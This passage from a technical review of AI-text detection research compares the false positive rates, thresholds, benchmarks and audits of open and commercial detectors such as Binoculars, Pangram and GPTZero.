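The results with written reasoning come from only 30 texts per corpus, so the 0.898 could easily be off by 0.1. Adding labelled examples to the prompt usually made the larger models worse. Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.669 to 0.315 on HC3, and GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.847 to 0.716. All these chat models are old, so the table is weak evidence about what a current one could do.

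Much depends on how the researcher asks. Llama-2 tended to answer "no" whatever the text, so Baidya and colleagues asked whether a human had written it, which made "no" mean generated. They also measured the model's average preference between the two answers on 50 prompts and subtracted it:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(z_AI − z_human − c))),

where z_AI and z_human are the raw scores of the two answers and c is the average difference. Because c is the same for every text, it can move scores across a threshold but can't change their order. Any improvement in AUROC must have come from the new wording and other changes. Before these corrections, Llama-2's AUROC had been as low as 0.363.

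Mistral-7B creates a further problem because it wrote the generated half of ELI5. As a detector it had an AUROC between 0.363 and 0.540, and Baidya and colleagues conclude that a model cannot reliably recognise its own text. That is possible, since a model may rate its own phrasing as natural. But Mistral might also be poor at detecting text from any source, and it is not on the list of models whose prompts they corrected. A low score on ELI5 therefore can't show whether prompting is a weak method, Mistral is a weak detector or the text was too familiar.

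A fair test would have Mistral and unrelated models of similar size judge text from both Mistral and another generator. GPT-4o-mini's results raise the same doubt. It did worse on answers by ChatGPT, also an OpenAI model, than on Mistral's, but Baidya and colleagues think this is because Mistral's style is more distinctive.

### Older and newer models from the same company

Commercial generators change every few months, so a detector's training data soon become outdated. In a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, *On the Generalizability of AI-Generated Text Detection*, David (2026) measured this effect using four OpenAI models released from March 2023 to April 2025 and four Anthropic models released from March 2024 to May 2025. The human-written texts are scientific articles, Reddit stories and, for the OpenAI models only, BBC news.

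Binoculars fared badly with the newer models. The table gives its TPR at an FPR of 1%.

| Texts | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 62% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| News | 41% | 1% | 9% | 11% |
| Stories | 99% | 40% | 27% | 30% |

Binoculars detected 49% of academic texts written by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and 6% of those written by Claude 4 Sonnet. For stories, the rates were 94% and 81%. A RoBERTa-base model trained on text from the same generator detected between 95% and 100% of the texts in every case.

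David points out that most of this failure would not have shown up in AUROC. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.97 on GPT-4o's news articles but detected only 1% of them.

The trained detectors had their own difficulty when the generator changed. For each model, David trained a RoBERTa-base on that model's text and tested it on the text of all four models from the same company. These are the TPRs at an FPR of 1%, averaged over ten training runs:

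| Detector's training text | GPT-3.5 texts | GPT-4o texts | GPT-4.1 texts | o4-mini texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 97% | 92% | 57% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 98% | 81% | 53% |
| GPT-4.1 | 65% | 80% | 96% | 75% |
| o4-mini | 56% | 76% | 96% | 98% |

| Detector's training text | Claude 3 Opus texts | Claude 3.5 Sonnet texts | Claude 3.7 Sonnet texts | Claude 4 Sonnet texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
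| Claude 3 Opus | 85% | 69% | 55% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 58% | 91% | 79% | 85% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 43% | 81% | 89% | 88% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 48% | 87% | 92% | 96% |

David finds that detectors trained on newer models handle text from older models better than the reverse. This is true for OpenAI's models: the detector trained on GPT-3.5 caught 22% of o4-mini's texts, while the one trained on o4-mini caught 56% of GPT-3.5's. Excluding the pair GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which OpenAI released in the same month, the average true positive rate is 61% when detectors trained on an older model are tested on a newer one, and 73% when detectors trained on a newer model are tested on an older one.

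For Anthropic the averages are 72% from older to newer and 68% from newer to older, so the asymmetry disappears or reverses. Age may not be the main cause in either family, since Opus is a larger kind of model than the Sonnets and o4-mini is a small model that reasons before it answers. The Anthropic datasets also have only about 800 human texts per model, and the test set is only part of these, so fewer than eight texts determine the threshold for a 1% FPR.

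The last experiment aimed at far fewer false alarms. David trained DeBERTa-v3-large on several generators at once, then trained it further on the hardest cases, mainly human texts with high scores and generated texts near the threshold. The detector splits a document into windows of up to 256 tokens. For each window w, it looks up p(w), the share of human windows of similar length that score at least as high. The document's score comes from its most suspicious window:

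S = −log₁₀ min p(w).

If only one human window in a thousand looks as suspicious, S is 3. Setting the threshold on S requires only human texts, which are easy to collect. David used pools of millions of documents to check the false positive rate.

At an FPR of 0.1%, the detector for OpenAI's models caught 34% of GPT-3.5's texts and 73% of GPT-4o's on average. But three training runs that differed only in their random seed caught 11%, 22% and 68% of GPT-3.5's texts, so the result of a single run could have been misleading.

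David's claim of a fourfold reduction in false alarms, from about 1% to about 0.25%, is based on results for GPT-4o. The detector caught 90% of GPT-4o texts at an FPR of 0.23%, but catching 90% of GPT-3.5 texts required an FPR of 1.16%. The 1% starting point is a level common in earlier studies. The extra training may well have helped, but the thesis does not show by how much, because David did not measure the same DeBERTa's FPR before that training.

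### One threshold for every source

David set thresholds on human texts from the same genres as the test. *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which each detector keeps the threshold that gave it the best balanced accuracy on HC3 PLUS, a corpus that adds translations, summaries and paraphrases to HC3. The main test on outside data uses M4, with 78,766 English texts from five sources and eight generators.

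RoBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 99.5% on HC3 PLUS's answers and 86.6% on its translations, summaries and paraphrases. On M4 it averaged 77.9%, and BERT averaged 79.6%. These similar averages hide very different false positive rates:

| Human texts in M4 | FPR, BERT | FPR, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 10% | 52% |
| WikiHow | 7% | 49% |
| Reddit | 1% | 46% |
| arXiv | 42% | 0% |
| Peer reviews | 0% | 1% |

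The two encoders were trained on the same texts, yet BERT wrongly flagged many scientific abstracts and RoBERTa flagged none. A user couldn't have predicted this from the encoders' results on HC3 PLUS. There is also no simple correction, because a higher threshold for RoBERTa would wrongly flag less human-written Wikipedia text but miss more generated abstracts.

The proposed detector adds 30 measures of style, such as readability and vocabulary, to DeBERTa-v3-base. A small network weights each measure according to the text, so readability can count for more in one passage than in another. The detector then joins the weighted measures to DeBERTa's vector and classifies the result. It averaged 83.2% on M4 over five training runs, compared with 77.3% for the zero-shot detector Fast-DetectGPT. The 85.9% in the abstract comes from the best configuration.

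It is unclear how much the style measures contribute. They raised BERT's average from 79.6% to 81.9%, but the comparison doesn't include DeBERTa without them. Removing the readability measures lowered the score by 1.7 points, not much more than the standard deviation between runs, which was 1.0.

The third corpus, AI-Text-Detection-Pile, has almost 1.4 million texts. The same detector caught 88% of the generated texts in it but also flagged 44% of the human-written ones. At these rates, if a tenth of the texts were generated, only about 18% of the detector's flags would be correct.

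The detector also missed more answers from a newer generator, even when the questions were familiar. On questions from HC3 PLUS, it missed 0.4% of answers by Gemini 2.0 Flash and 17.3% of answers by Gemini 3.0 Pro.

### The jobs that Wikipedia editors give to models

Most benchmarks ask a model to write a whole text from a title or a question. *TSM-BENCH* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2026) instead covers tasks that Wikipedia editors say they use models for. The models wrote an opening paragraph from retrieved sources, continued a human paragraph, summarised an article or rewrote a biased sentence in neutral language. Six generators produced 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese.

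Quaremba and colleagues first ran four existing detectors, without further training, on English texts that GPT-4o wrote for different tasks. They compared these tasks with the usual request to write a Wikipedia article about a given subject.

| Accuracy | Whole article | Opening paragraph | Continuation | Summary | Neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 97% | 56% | 47% | 58% | 53% |
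| Desklib's DeBERTa | 93% | 73% | 67% | 72% | 55% |
| RADAR | 92% | 61% | 58% | 54% | 55% |
| e5-small | 98% | 68% | 68% | 70% | 56% |

The 97% for Binoculars qualifies David's finding that it failed on GPT-4o, among other models. Here, Binoculars recognised almost all of GPT-4o's articles at its usual threshold. A newer generator alone is therefore not enough to make Binoculars fail. Its performance also depends on the kind of text and on how predictable the human texts in the comparison are.

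Binoculars averaged between 52% and 60% on the English tasks, even with a threshold chosen separately for each task and generator. A multilingual DeBERTa, fine-tuned for each combination, scored 89% on opening paragraphs, 86% on continuations and 90% on summaries. It scored only 63% on neutral rewrites of single sentences and 81% on those of whole paragraphs. A neutral rewrite keeps most of the human sentence, so the human and generated versions overlap heavily.

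In English, detectors trained on these harder texts also did well on easier ones. A DeBERTa trained on opening paragraphs and summaries got 93% on whole Wikipedia articles, 89% on news and 88% on Yelp reviews. A DeBERTa trained on whole Wikipedia articles got 100% on that kind of text but 50% on the editing tasks, no better than guessing. The pattern was weaker in Vietnamese, where training on whole articles still gave 76% on the editing tasks.

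Quaremba and colleagues then looked for the tokens that most influenced the two English detectors. The one trained on whole articles relied heavily on marks such as "==" and "#", which format headings. It had partly learned how GPT-4o lays out an article, which doesn't help it classify a single paragraph.

However, a detector trained on one editing task doesn't always work on the others. A DeBERTa trained only on English continuations scored 92% on other continuations and about 50% on everything else. Quaremba and colleagues recommend training on a mixture of tasks but leave a full test of such mixtures to future work.

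### Adapting to unlabelled texts

All these detectors finish training before they classify new texts. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) proposes continuing to train on the new texts themselves. Shen and colleagues needed a few labelled texts from each new topic, whereas this method uses a large batch of unlabelled ones. A single text by a new model may look human, but many texts by that model share features that distinguish them from known human writing.

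The method is a form of positive-unlabelled learning. It needs one labelled class, here human text, and an unlabelled mixture of human and generated text. In its ideal form, it looks for the classifier f that

minimises P_U(f = human), subject to P_H(f = human) = 1,

where P_U is the share among the unlabelled texts and P_H the share among the known human ones. The condition forces f to accept all known human texts. If the human texts in the batch are of the same kind, f must accept them too. The only way left to lower P_U is to reject the generated texts, including those by a model that f has never seen.

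In practice the share of the batch that is human is unknown, so the program alternates between estimating that share and training the detector. Suppose 20% of known human texts get a very high "human" score but only 10% of the batch does. If no generated text scores that high, half the batch must be human. The program then sets aside the half with the highest human scores, treats the rest as generated and trains the detector again.

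Ren and colleagues tested the idea on single sentences from arXiv abstracts, using DistilBERT for both the adaptive and the ordinary detector. An ordinary detector trained on text from Llama 3.3 caught 55% of sentences by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Ordinary detectors trained on text from the generator they were tested on usually caught at least 89%. The adaptive detector came close to or exceeded that level without labelled text from the new generator.

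The gain was larger on text written to evade detection. In the last of three rounds, the ordinary detector caught 49% of the generated sentences and the adaptive one caught 99%. Their balanced accuracies, 69.3% and 94.4%, imply that both wrongly flagged about 10% of the human sentences.

That also complicates the paper's headline comparison with Pangram's commercial detector, which detected 27.0% of such texts against 93.3% for the adaptive method. Pangram's balanced accuracy of 63.5% implies that it flagged no human text. It also classified whole abstracts, while the adaptive detector classified sentences. The two detection rates therefore come from different tests with very different false positive rates.

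Pangram also had difficulty with a new model, GPT 5.4. Soon after the model appeared in March 2026, Ren and colleagues found that Pangram classed only 34% of the model's abstracts as generated or AI-assisted. Pangram reported a detection rate of 99.5%, and Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or their unusual prompt and data may explain the gap. The rate in their test rose considerably after Pangram updated its detector in May.

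Human writing also changes over time. Ren and colleagues trained detectors on abstracts from 2010 and tested them on later ones written before chatbots were common. The ordinary detector's FPR rose from 14% in 2010 to 27% in 2020. For this test, they reversed the adaptive method, making generated text the labelled class so that the detector could learn new habits in human writing from the batch. The reversed version's FPR stayed at about 10%, but it was worse at catching generated text.

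Adaptation relies on the strong assumptions that some classifier can separate the two classes and that the batch contains enough text from the new generator to reveal the patterns in its output. Half the unlabelled sentences were generated in the tests with new models, and three quarters were in the tests with evasive text.

The human texts in the batch must also resemble the labelled ones. In the tests with new generators, both sets came from arXiv abstracts of the same year. If the batch contained human essays on a new subject, the method might reject them, because rejecting anything unlike the known human texts lowers P_U. Ren and colleagues did not test what happens when the human and generated texts both change, and they warn that someone could deliberately contaminate the batch.

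Even when the detector works, its verdict on a writer's text depends partly on what other people submitted. PAN's rules would exclude such a detector because they require software to judge each text independently.

### Generators missing from these tests

Results for one company's models may not hold for another's. Baidya and colleagues used no generated text from Claude, Gemini or any OpenAI model after the original ChatGPT. David covered only OpenAI and Anthropic models. Quaremba and colleagues included Google, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral models, along with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, but none from Anthropic.

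Ren and colleagues used the most recent generators, including GPT 5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but they tested only scientific abstracts and again did not include Claude. The newest Claude model in any of the five studies is Claude 4 Sonnet, from May 2025.

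## The RAID leaderboard and tests of commercial detectors

Most of the detectors compared so far are research systems that others can inspect and retrain. Schools and publishers often pay for a commercial service instead, which outsiders can query but not inspect. RAID scores both kinds on the same texts, and since 2025 several independent groups have tested the commercial detectors more closely.

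### The ranking at RAID's launch

Dugan and colleagues collected 14,971 human texts of eight kinds: paper abstracts, books, news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. They gave each title to 11 generators, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral-7B. Each generator wrote one version by always picking the most likely token and another by sampling at random. The open models wrote two more with a penalty on repeated tokens. The generators produced 509,014 texts in total, and 11 automatic alterations, such as misspellings and paraphrases, brought the collection to about 6.3 million. Dugan and colleagues have since expanded it to over 10 million documents in 11 genres.

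The table gives each detector's 2024 TPR on unaltered texts, at RAID's usual FPR of 5%. The last two columns are simple averages over the generators in each group.

| Detector | All texts | Six chat models | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originality.ai (commercial) | 85.0% | 90.9% | 81.1% |
| Binoculars | 79.6% | 91.2% | 74.1% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 73.6% | 81.3% | 71.1% |
| Winston (commercial) | 71.0% | 92.7% | 52.0% |
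| RADAR | 70.9% | 79.0% | 63.4% |
| GPTZero (commercial) | 66.5% | 91.9% | 41.3% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa-base | 59.1% | 58.2% | 59.3% |

Originality.ai ranked first because of its results on text from models not tuned for chat, such as GPT-2. On text from chat models it came fourth, and the top four detectors were within two points of each other. GPTZero's sixth place is therefore misleading for anyone who wants to detect text from a chatbot.

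The leading detector, Originality.ai, was also fragile. One character-level alteration cut its detection rate from 85.0% to 9.3%, while GPTZero's rate under the same alteration was 66.2%. Binoculars detected every news article that GPT-4 generated by always choosing the most likely token, but only 0.1% of those that Mistral-7B generated by sampling with a repetition penalty.

Some detectors could not operate at a low false positive rate. The lowest rate Originality.ai could reach was 0.62%, and the lowest for ZeroGPT, another commercial detector, was 16.9%. This happens when a detector gives many human texts its highest possible score. The same problem determined the most striking result of a later audit.

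### What changed when teams could train on RAID

In their 2024 comparison, Dugan and colleagues trained no detectors on RAID. Task 3 at COLING 2025 allowed teams to train on it, and the hidden test texts came from the same eight domains and 11 generators as the public texts. Nine teams submitted 23 detectors, which Dugan and colleagues again scored at a false positive rate of 5%.

| Entry | Method | Unaltered texts | Altered texts |
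|---|---|---|---|
| Leidos v1.0.3 | Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, two classes | 99.4% | 97.2% |
| Leidos v1.0.2 | Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, several classes | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| Pangram | Detector based on a decoder | 99.3% | 97.7% |
| USTC-BUPT | Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large | 98.1% | 92.7% |
| ALERT v1.1 | Ensemble of two models of writing style | 91.8% | 82.6% |
| LuxVeri | Ensemble of two RoBERTa models | 82.6% | 76.0% |
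| LuxVeri | Single RoBERTa-base | 81.3% | 80.1% |
| Binoculars | Zero-shot baseline | 79.0% | 71.3% |
| MOSAIC-4 | Zero-shot ensemble of four language models | 75.2% | 69.3% |

The top-scoring detectors were single fine-tuned models. LuxVeri's ensemble scored 1.3 points higher than the team's own RoBERTa-base model on unaltered texts but 4.1 points lower on altered ones. LuxVeri's low scores may be due more to its training data than to its design, since *LuxVeri at GenAI Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that the team fine-tuned on only about 10% of the public texts.

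Three of the top four teams concentrated their training on difficult examples. USTC-BUPT used focal loss, which multiplies each text's cross-entropy loss by (1 − q)^γ, where q is the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. With the team's γ of 2.5, the loss falls to 0.3% of its usual value for a text at q = 0.9 and to 18% for one at q = 0.5. Leidos won without such a method, so concentrating on difficult examples is evidently not essential.

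A small DistilRoBERTa matched a commercial detector, which suggests that the test had become too easy to show differences between good detectors. Some texts also contained obvious clues, such as the numbered steps that appeared in every generated recipe but in no human one. When Dugan and colleagues removed the worst of these clues and retrained a RoBERTa-base, its score fell from 92.7 to 89.7. In the English task at the same workshop, where the training data did not include the test sources, the winner had a macro-F1 of only 83.

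The organisers set a separate threshold for each detector in each domain, using the human half of the test set. The scoring therefore doesn't penalise a detector that, at a single threshold, would flag almost no human-written news but 40% of human-written recipes. A user who doesn't sort texts by genre would see all those false alarms. Each domain also has only 200 human test texts, so the threshold depends on just ten of them.

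### The leaderboard since then

RAID's leaderboard still accepts new detectors and relies on developers to say whether they trained their detectors on RAID. In an undated post written after the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPTZero reports that its detector ranked second, catching 95.7% of unaltered generated texts at a false positive rate of 1%. SpeedAI, a service for the Chinese market, ranked first, though later entries may have changed the order.

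GPTZero says that it does not "prioritize" some of RAID's domains and generators in training, which leaves open whether it trained on any of the public texts. It also says that its detection rate exceeds 99% when discontinued generators are excluded. This fits the 2024 results, in which GPTZero was weak on text from older models. The remaining differences among the top detectors on the leaderboard may therefore come largely from kinds of text that few people still generate.

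### How companies build their detectors

For its entry in Task 3, the company Pangram first trained a decoder-based detector on text from many domains, languages, prompts and generators. It then ran the detector on RAID's training set, added the generated texts with the largest errors and their human counterparts to the training data, and trained again. A separate program normalised each text before scoring, which undoes many character-level changes.

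Epoch AI, a research group, similarly describes the commercial version of Pangram as a neural classifier that does not use perplexity. Pangram credits its low FPR to repeated "hard-negative mining", which means searching for human texts that the detector wrongly flags and training on them. David's DeBERTa used the same idea. A company with a very large archive of human writing can find rare mistakes that would not appear in a benchmark of a few thousand texts.

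Epoch AI describes Originality.ai as a classifier trained on labelled human and generated texts, and GPTZero as a detector that uses perplexity and its variation within a text. The description of GPTZero is probably incomplete, because the company says it trains the detector on reviews, blogs, news and novels.

The services also report different kinds of output. GPTZero estimates the probabilities that a text is human, generated or mixed, and can add finer labels such as "lightly edited by AI". Pangram has replaced its yes-or-no verdict with a percentage, according to *one pager brief on pangram labs* (2026). Anyone comparing the services must first decide which of these outputs to treat as a score.

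### A fixed limit on false alarms

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared Pangram, Originality.ai, GPTZero and OpenAI's old RoBERTa classifier. They chose 1,992 human texts from before 2020 and had GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each write a counterpart of similar length. The table shows the make-up of the human texts and the share that each commercial detector flagged.

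| Genre | Texts | Average words | Pangram | Originality.ai | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 200 | 80 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.4% |
| Restaurant reviews | 100 | 133 | 0.8% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| Blogs | 200 | 199 | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
| News | 300 | 460 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| Résumés | 192 | 790 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Novel excerpts | 1,000 | 967 | 0% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

These rates overstate how well all three detectors would perform in practice. Jabarian and Imas gave each one the threshold that maximised TPR minus FPR in each genre, which they could do only because they knew which texts were generated. A customer could not have guessed Pangram's best thresholds, which were 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 0.9994 for résumés.

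Their other method, the policy cap, is closer to a customer's problem. An institution first decides what share x of human texts it can tolerate flagging. Each detector then gets the threshold that solves

minimise FNR(τ), subject to FPR(τ) ≤ x,

and the detector with the lowest remaining FNR wins. RAID's rule is a cap of 5%. A university worried about false accusations might choose a low cap, and a site that only sends suspicious reviews to a moderator could afford a higher one.

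The ranges below run across the four generators.

| Detector | FPR at threshold 0.5 | FNR at threshold 0.5 | FNR with a 1% cap | FNR with a 0.5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.1–0.35% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.25–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.8–23.0% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa | 95.0% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

At the ordinary threshold, GPTZero missed fewer texts than Pangram from three of the four generators, but it caught none when the false positive rate (FPR) was capped at 0.5%. Its FPR stayed at 0.71% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human texts had scores near the top of the scale. The cap allows only about ten false positives. If those 14 texts all share the maximum score, a threshold high enough to avoid flagging even one of them would flag no text at all.

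Pangram had no such cluster. It flagged no human text at a threshold of 0.5, so Jabarian and Imas could lower the threshold without exceeding the cap, and Pangram then caught most of the texts it had missed. Originality.ai also remained usable, but it missed 23% of Claude Opus 4's texts, and its FPR of 0.55% was slightly over the cap.

The audit supports Pangram's lead over these rivals in 2025, but not the general conclusion that commercial detectors outperform open ones, because its only open detector was the unretrained baseline that Shen and colleagues criticise. Half of the human texts were long novel excerpts, which are easy to classify. On texts under 50 words, Pangram flagged 1.9% of human Amazon reviews and 2.5% of human restaurant reviews as generated, so a review site that adopted the pooled threshold could not count on an FPR of 0.5%.

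### Did the audit read the right number?

GPTZero objected that Jabarian and Imas had used the wrong field in its output. They took the average of the sentence scores, whereas the company recommends a separate estimate for the whole document. The objection matters because the 100% result depends entirely on ties at the top of the sentence average, and a different field could order the same texts differently.

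The company then ran its own comparison on the audit's texts and reported one false alarm among 1,992 human texts and 52 misses among 7,968 generated ones. For Pangram, it reported one false alarm and 85 misses. If these figures are right, GPTZero also meets a 0.5% cap on false alarms without missing more generated texts. But the company used a version from December 2025, four months after the audit appeared, so the rerun does not show how the version that Jabarian and Imas tested would have scored with the correct field. A difference of 33 texts is also weak evidence that GPTZero is more accurate than Pangram.

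Epoch AI later tested both services independently, in the versions available in June 2026. For the human sample, it used 495 passages of about 500 words each, written before ChatGPT by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the generated passages, half from a short prompt and half in imitation of a particular author.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | Missed, short prompt | Missed, imitation | Missed, imitation of scientists |
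|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 3.3.2 | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 30 of 297 | 25 of 99 |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 32 of 297 | 24 of 99 |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 53 of 297 | 29 of 99 |

Pangram and GPTZero are nearly tied here. Both missed about a quarter of the imitated scientific passages, and Gemini's were the hardest to detect. Epoch AI counted "mixed" verdicts as misses. Counting them as detections would lower the miss rate on imitations from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero, widening the gap between them from about one percentage point to three.

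Real student writing gives similar evidence about false alarms. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme, each with five essays of 250 to 500 words. In the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT, GPTZero gave virtually no essays a high-confidence classification as AI-written. They found no sign of a higher FPR for international applicants. GPTZero gave them free access, but the company does not control the essay dates used to check its results.

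### Who wrote an abstract that a model has polished?

The reassuring results for unedited human text leave open what a detector should do with a human draft that a model has improved. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, examined this with 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, 306 from 2013 to 2015 and 336 from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash polished each abstract on its own, polished it again with access to the whole article, and wrote a new abstract from the article alone. Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero then scored every version, with a threshold of 0.5.

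| Texts flagged | Pangram, 2013–15 | GPTZero, 2013–15 | Pangram, 2023–25 | GPTZero, 2023–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 0% | 0% | 14.9% | 8.9% |
| Polished, abstract only | 64.4% | 37.6% | 80.1% | 48.5% |
| Polished with the article | 80.1% | 45.4% | 82.1% | 51.2% |
| New abstract by the model | 97.4% | 84.3% | 97.3% | 85.1% |

Pangram labels 64.4% of polished abstracts as generated. That is an FNR of 35.6% if polished abstracts count as generated, or an FPR of 64.4% if they count as human. Improving the detector cannot resolve this, because the correct label depends on which definition is used.

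Karr and colleagues lean towards the second reading. They treat polishing as a stand-in for the help that many institutions permit, and warn that honest writers risk punishment while cheats escape. After a program had disguised the model's rewrites, both detectors caught about 4% or fewer. But a detector's resistance to one disguising program is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to another. Jabarian and Imas had tested a different program, and found that Pangram missed at most 5% of texts in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%.

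The prompt in this study asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, and did not limit the changes to grammar, so the polishing was not especially light. Pangram separated the polished abstracts of 2013–15 from the originals with an AUROC of 0.98, so it was detecting a real change in the wording. It can't detect who had the ideas, which is what a rule against plagiarism or ghostwriting is usually about.

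Other researchers define AI-written text differently. Isley and colleagues studied a master's programme that forbade all use of generative AI, and they classified essays as AI-written if a model had rewritten them. GPTZero has a label for light editing, but it counted text with that label as AI-written when it reran the Chicago audit. PAN's task used six categories instead of two, and accuracy was much lower. An institution has to specify which kinds of help it forbids before it can interpret a detector's error rate.

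Even human editing can change a detector's score. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared academic texts by non-native writers before and after human editing. Heavy editing moved the entropy score 0.71 standard deviations toward generated text. Simple zero-shot measures, such as log-likelihood, flagged over 99% of the texts before they were edited. A rate that high suggests a badly placed threshold, and it can't show a bias against non-native writers because the study had no native writers for comparison.

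### Flags on recent abstracts, and how often detectors agree

Flags on recent original abstracts also need careful interpretation, because nobody knows which authors used a model. Pangram flagged 2.1% of chemistry abstracts and 26.6% of theology abstracts from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 1.1% and 15.2%, respectively. Karr and colleagues take this as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across fields and tell readers to expect more flags outside the sciences.

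Neither detector flagged any of the 152 political science and theology abstracts from 2013–15, but Pangram flagged about 40 of the 158 from 2023–25. If the style of these fields caused the flags, the detectors should have flagged some of the earlier abstracts too. It is more likely that authors were using language models more, though human academic prose may also have changed.

Karr and colleagues measured agreement between the two detectors with Cohen's kappa,

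κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of texts on which the detectors agree and p_e the share expected if they flagged texts independently at their usual rates. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the 1,224 versions of the older abstracts, κ was 0.50. Pangram flagged about 60% of them and GPTZero about 42%, so

p_e = 0.60 × 0.42 + 0.40 × 0.58 ≈ 0.48, and p_o ≈ 0.74.

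Pangram and GPTZero disagreed on about 26% of the texts. The figures imply that Pangram alone flagged about 22% and GPTZero alone about 4%. Most of the disagreement therefore arises because Pangram flags polished text more readily, and only a little comes from contradictory results about which texts look generated. A second detector is a useful check on the first only if the user knows which kind of disagreement is occurring. After the texts were run through the disguising program, κ, a measure of agreement between the detectors, fell to about 0.2.

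### How many human texts would prove a rate of 1 in 50,000?

When GPTZero announced version 5.0, it claimed that the new version is the most accurate detector on 9 of 11 major benchmarks, ahead of Pangram 4, and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 50,000 essay-length texts. The announcement does not name the 11 benchmarks or give the number of human texts used to measure the error rate. For an earlier version, 4.3b, GPTZero had published a false positive rate of 0.08%, or 1 in 1,250. The new figure is 40 times lower, but the two rates may come from different test texts.

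The number of texts such a claim requires is easy to work out. If the true FPR is p, the chance that a detector clears all of n independent human texts is (1 − p)^n. To support the statement that the rate is below p with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05,  so  n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p.

For p = 1/50,000, n is about 150,000, with no false alarms allowed. If there is one false alarm, n rises to about 237,000. Solving the same formula for p gives the highest FPR that each published test can't rule out.

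| Human texts tested | False alarms | Highest FPR still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 306 abstracts from 2013–15 (Karr and colleagues) | 0 | 1.0% |
| 495 passages (Epoch AI) | 0 | 0.6% |
| 1,992 texts, Pangram at threshold 0.5 (Jabarian and Imas) | 0 | 0.15% |
| 150,000 texts | 0 | 0.002% |

A detector with a perfect score on Epoch AI's passages could thus still flag 1 in 170 human-written texts. Even that is optimistic, because each author supplied five passages. If a detector always gives an author's passages the same verdict, the test has only 99 independent cases and can't rule out a false positive rate of 3%. These estimates also apply only to writing like the sample. A detector could do well on 150,000 American essays and still do badly on theses by Kazakh students.

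GPTZero also offers $1,000 to the first person who finds a human text of at least 750 words, from 2020 or earlier, that version 5.0 scores as 75% AI or more. It offers another $100 for each accepted example of at least 300 published words. People may well find real errors this way, but the bounty can't establish an error rate because nobody counts how many texts they try.

There is less independent evidence on the newest versions than on their predecessors. Measurements by Visokay and colleagues imply that Pangram 4 caught about 87% of 2,891 generated texts from RAID. GPTZero's announcement cites a study of 187 novels by African and diaspora writers, published between 2000 and 2026, in which GPTZero scored every book as 0% AI and Pangram scored one above 1%. If humans wrote all 187, zero false positives would support an FPR below about 1.6%, a limit 800 times the rate the company claims.
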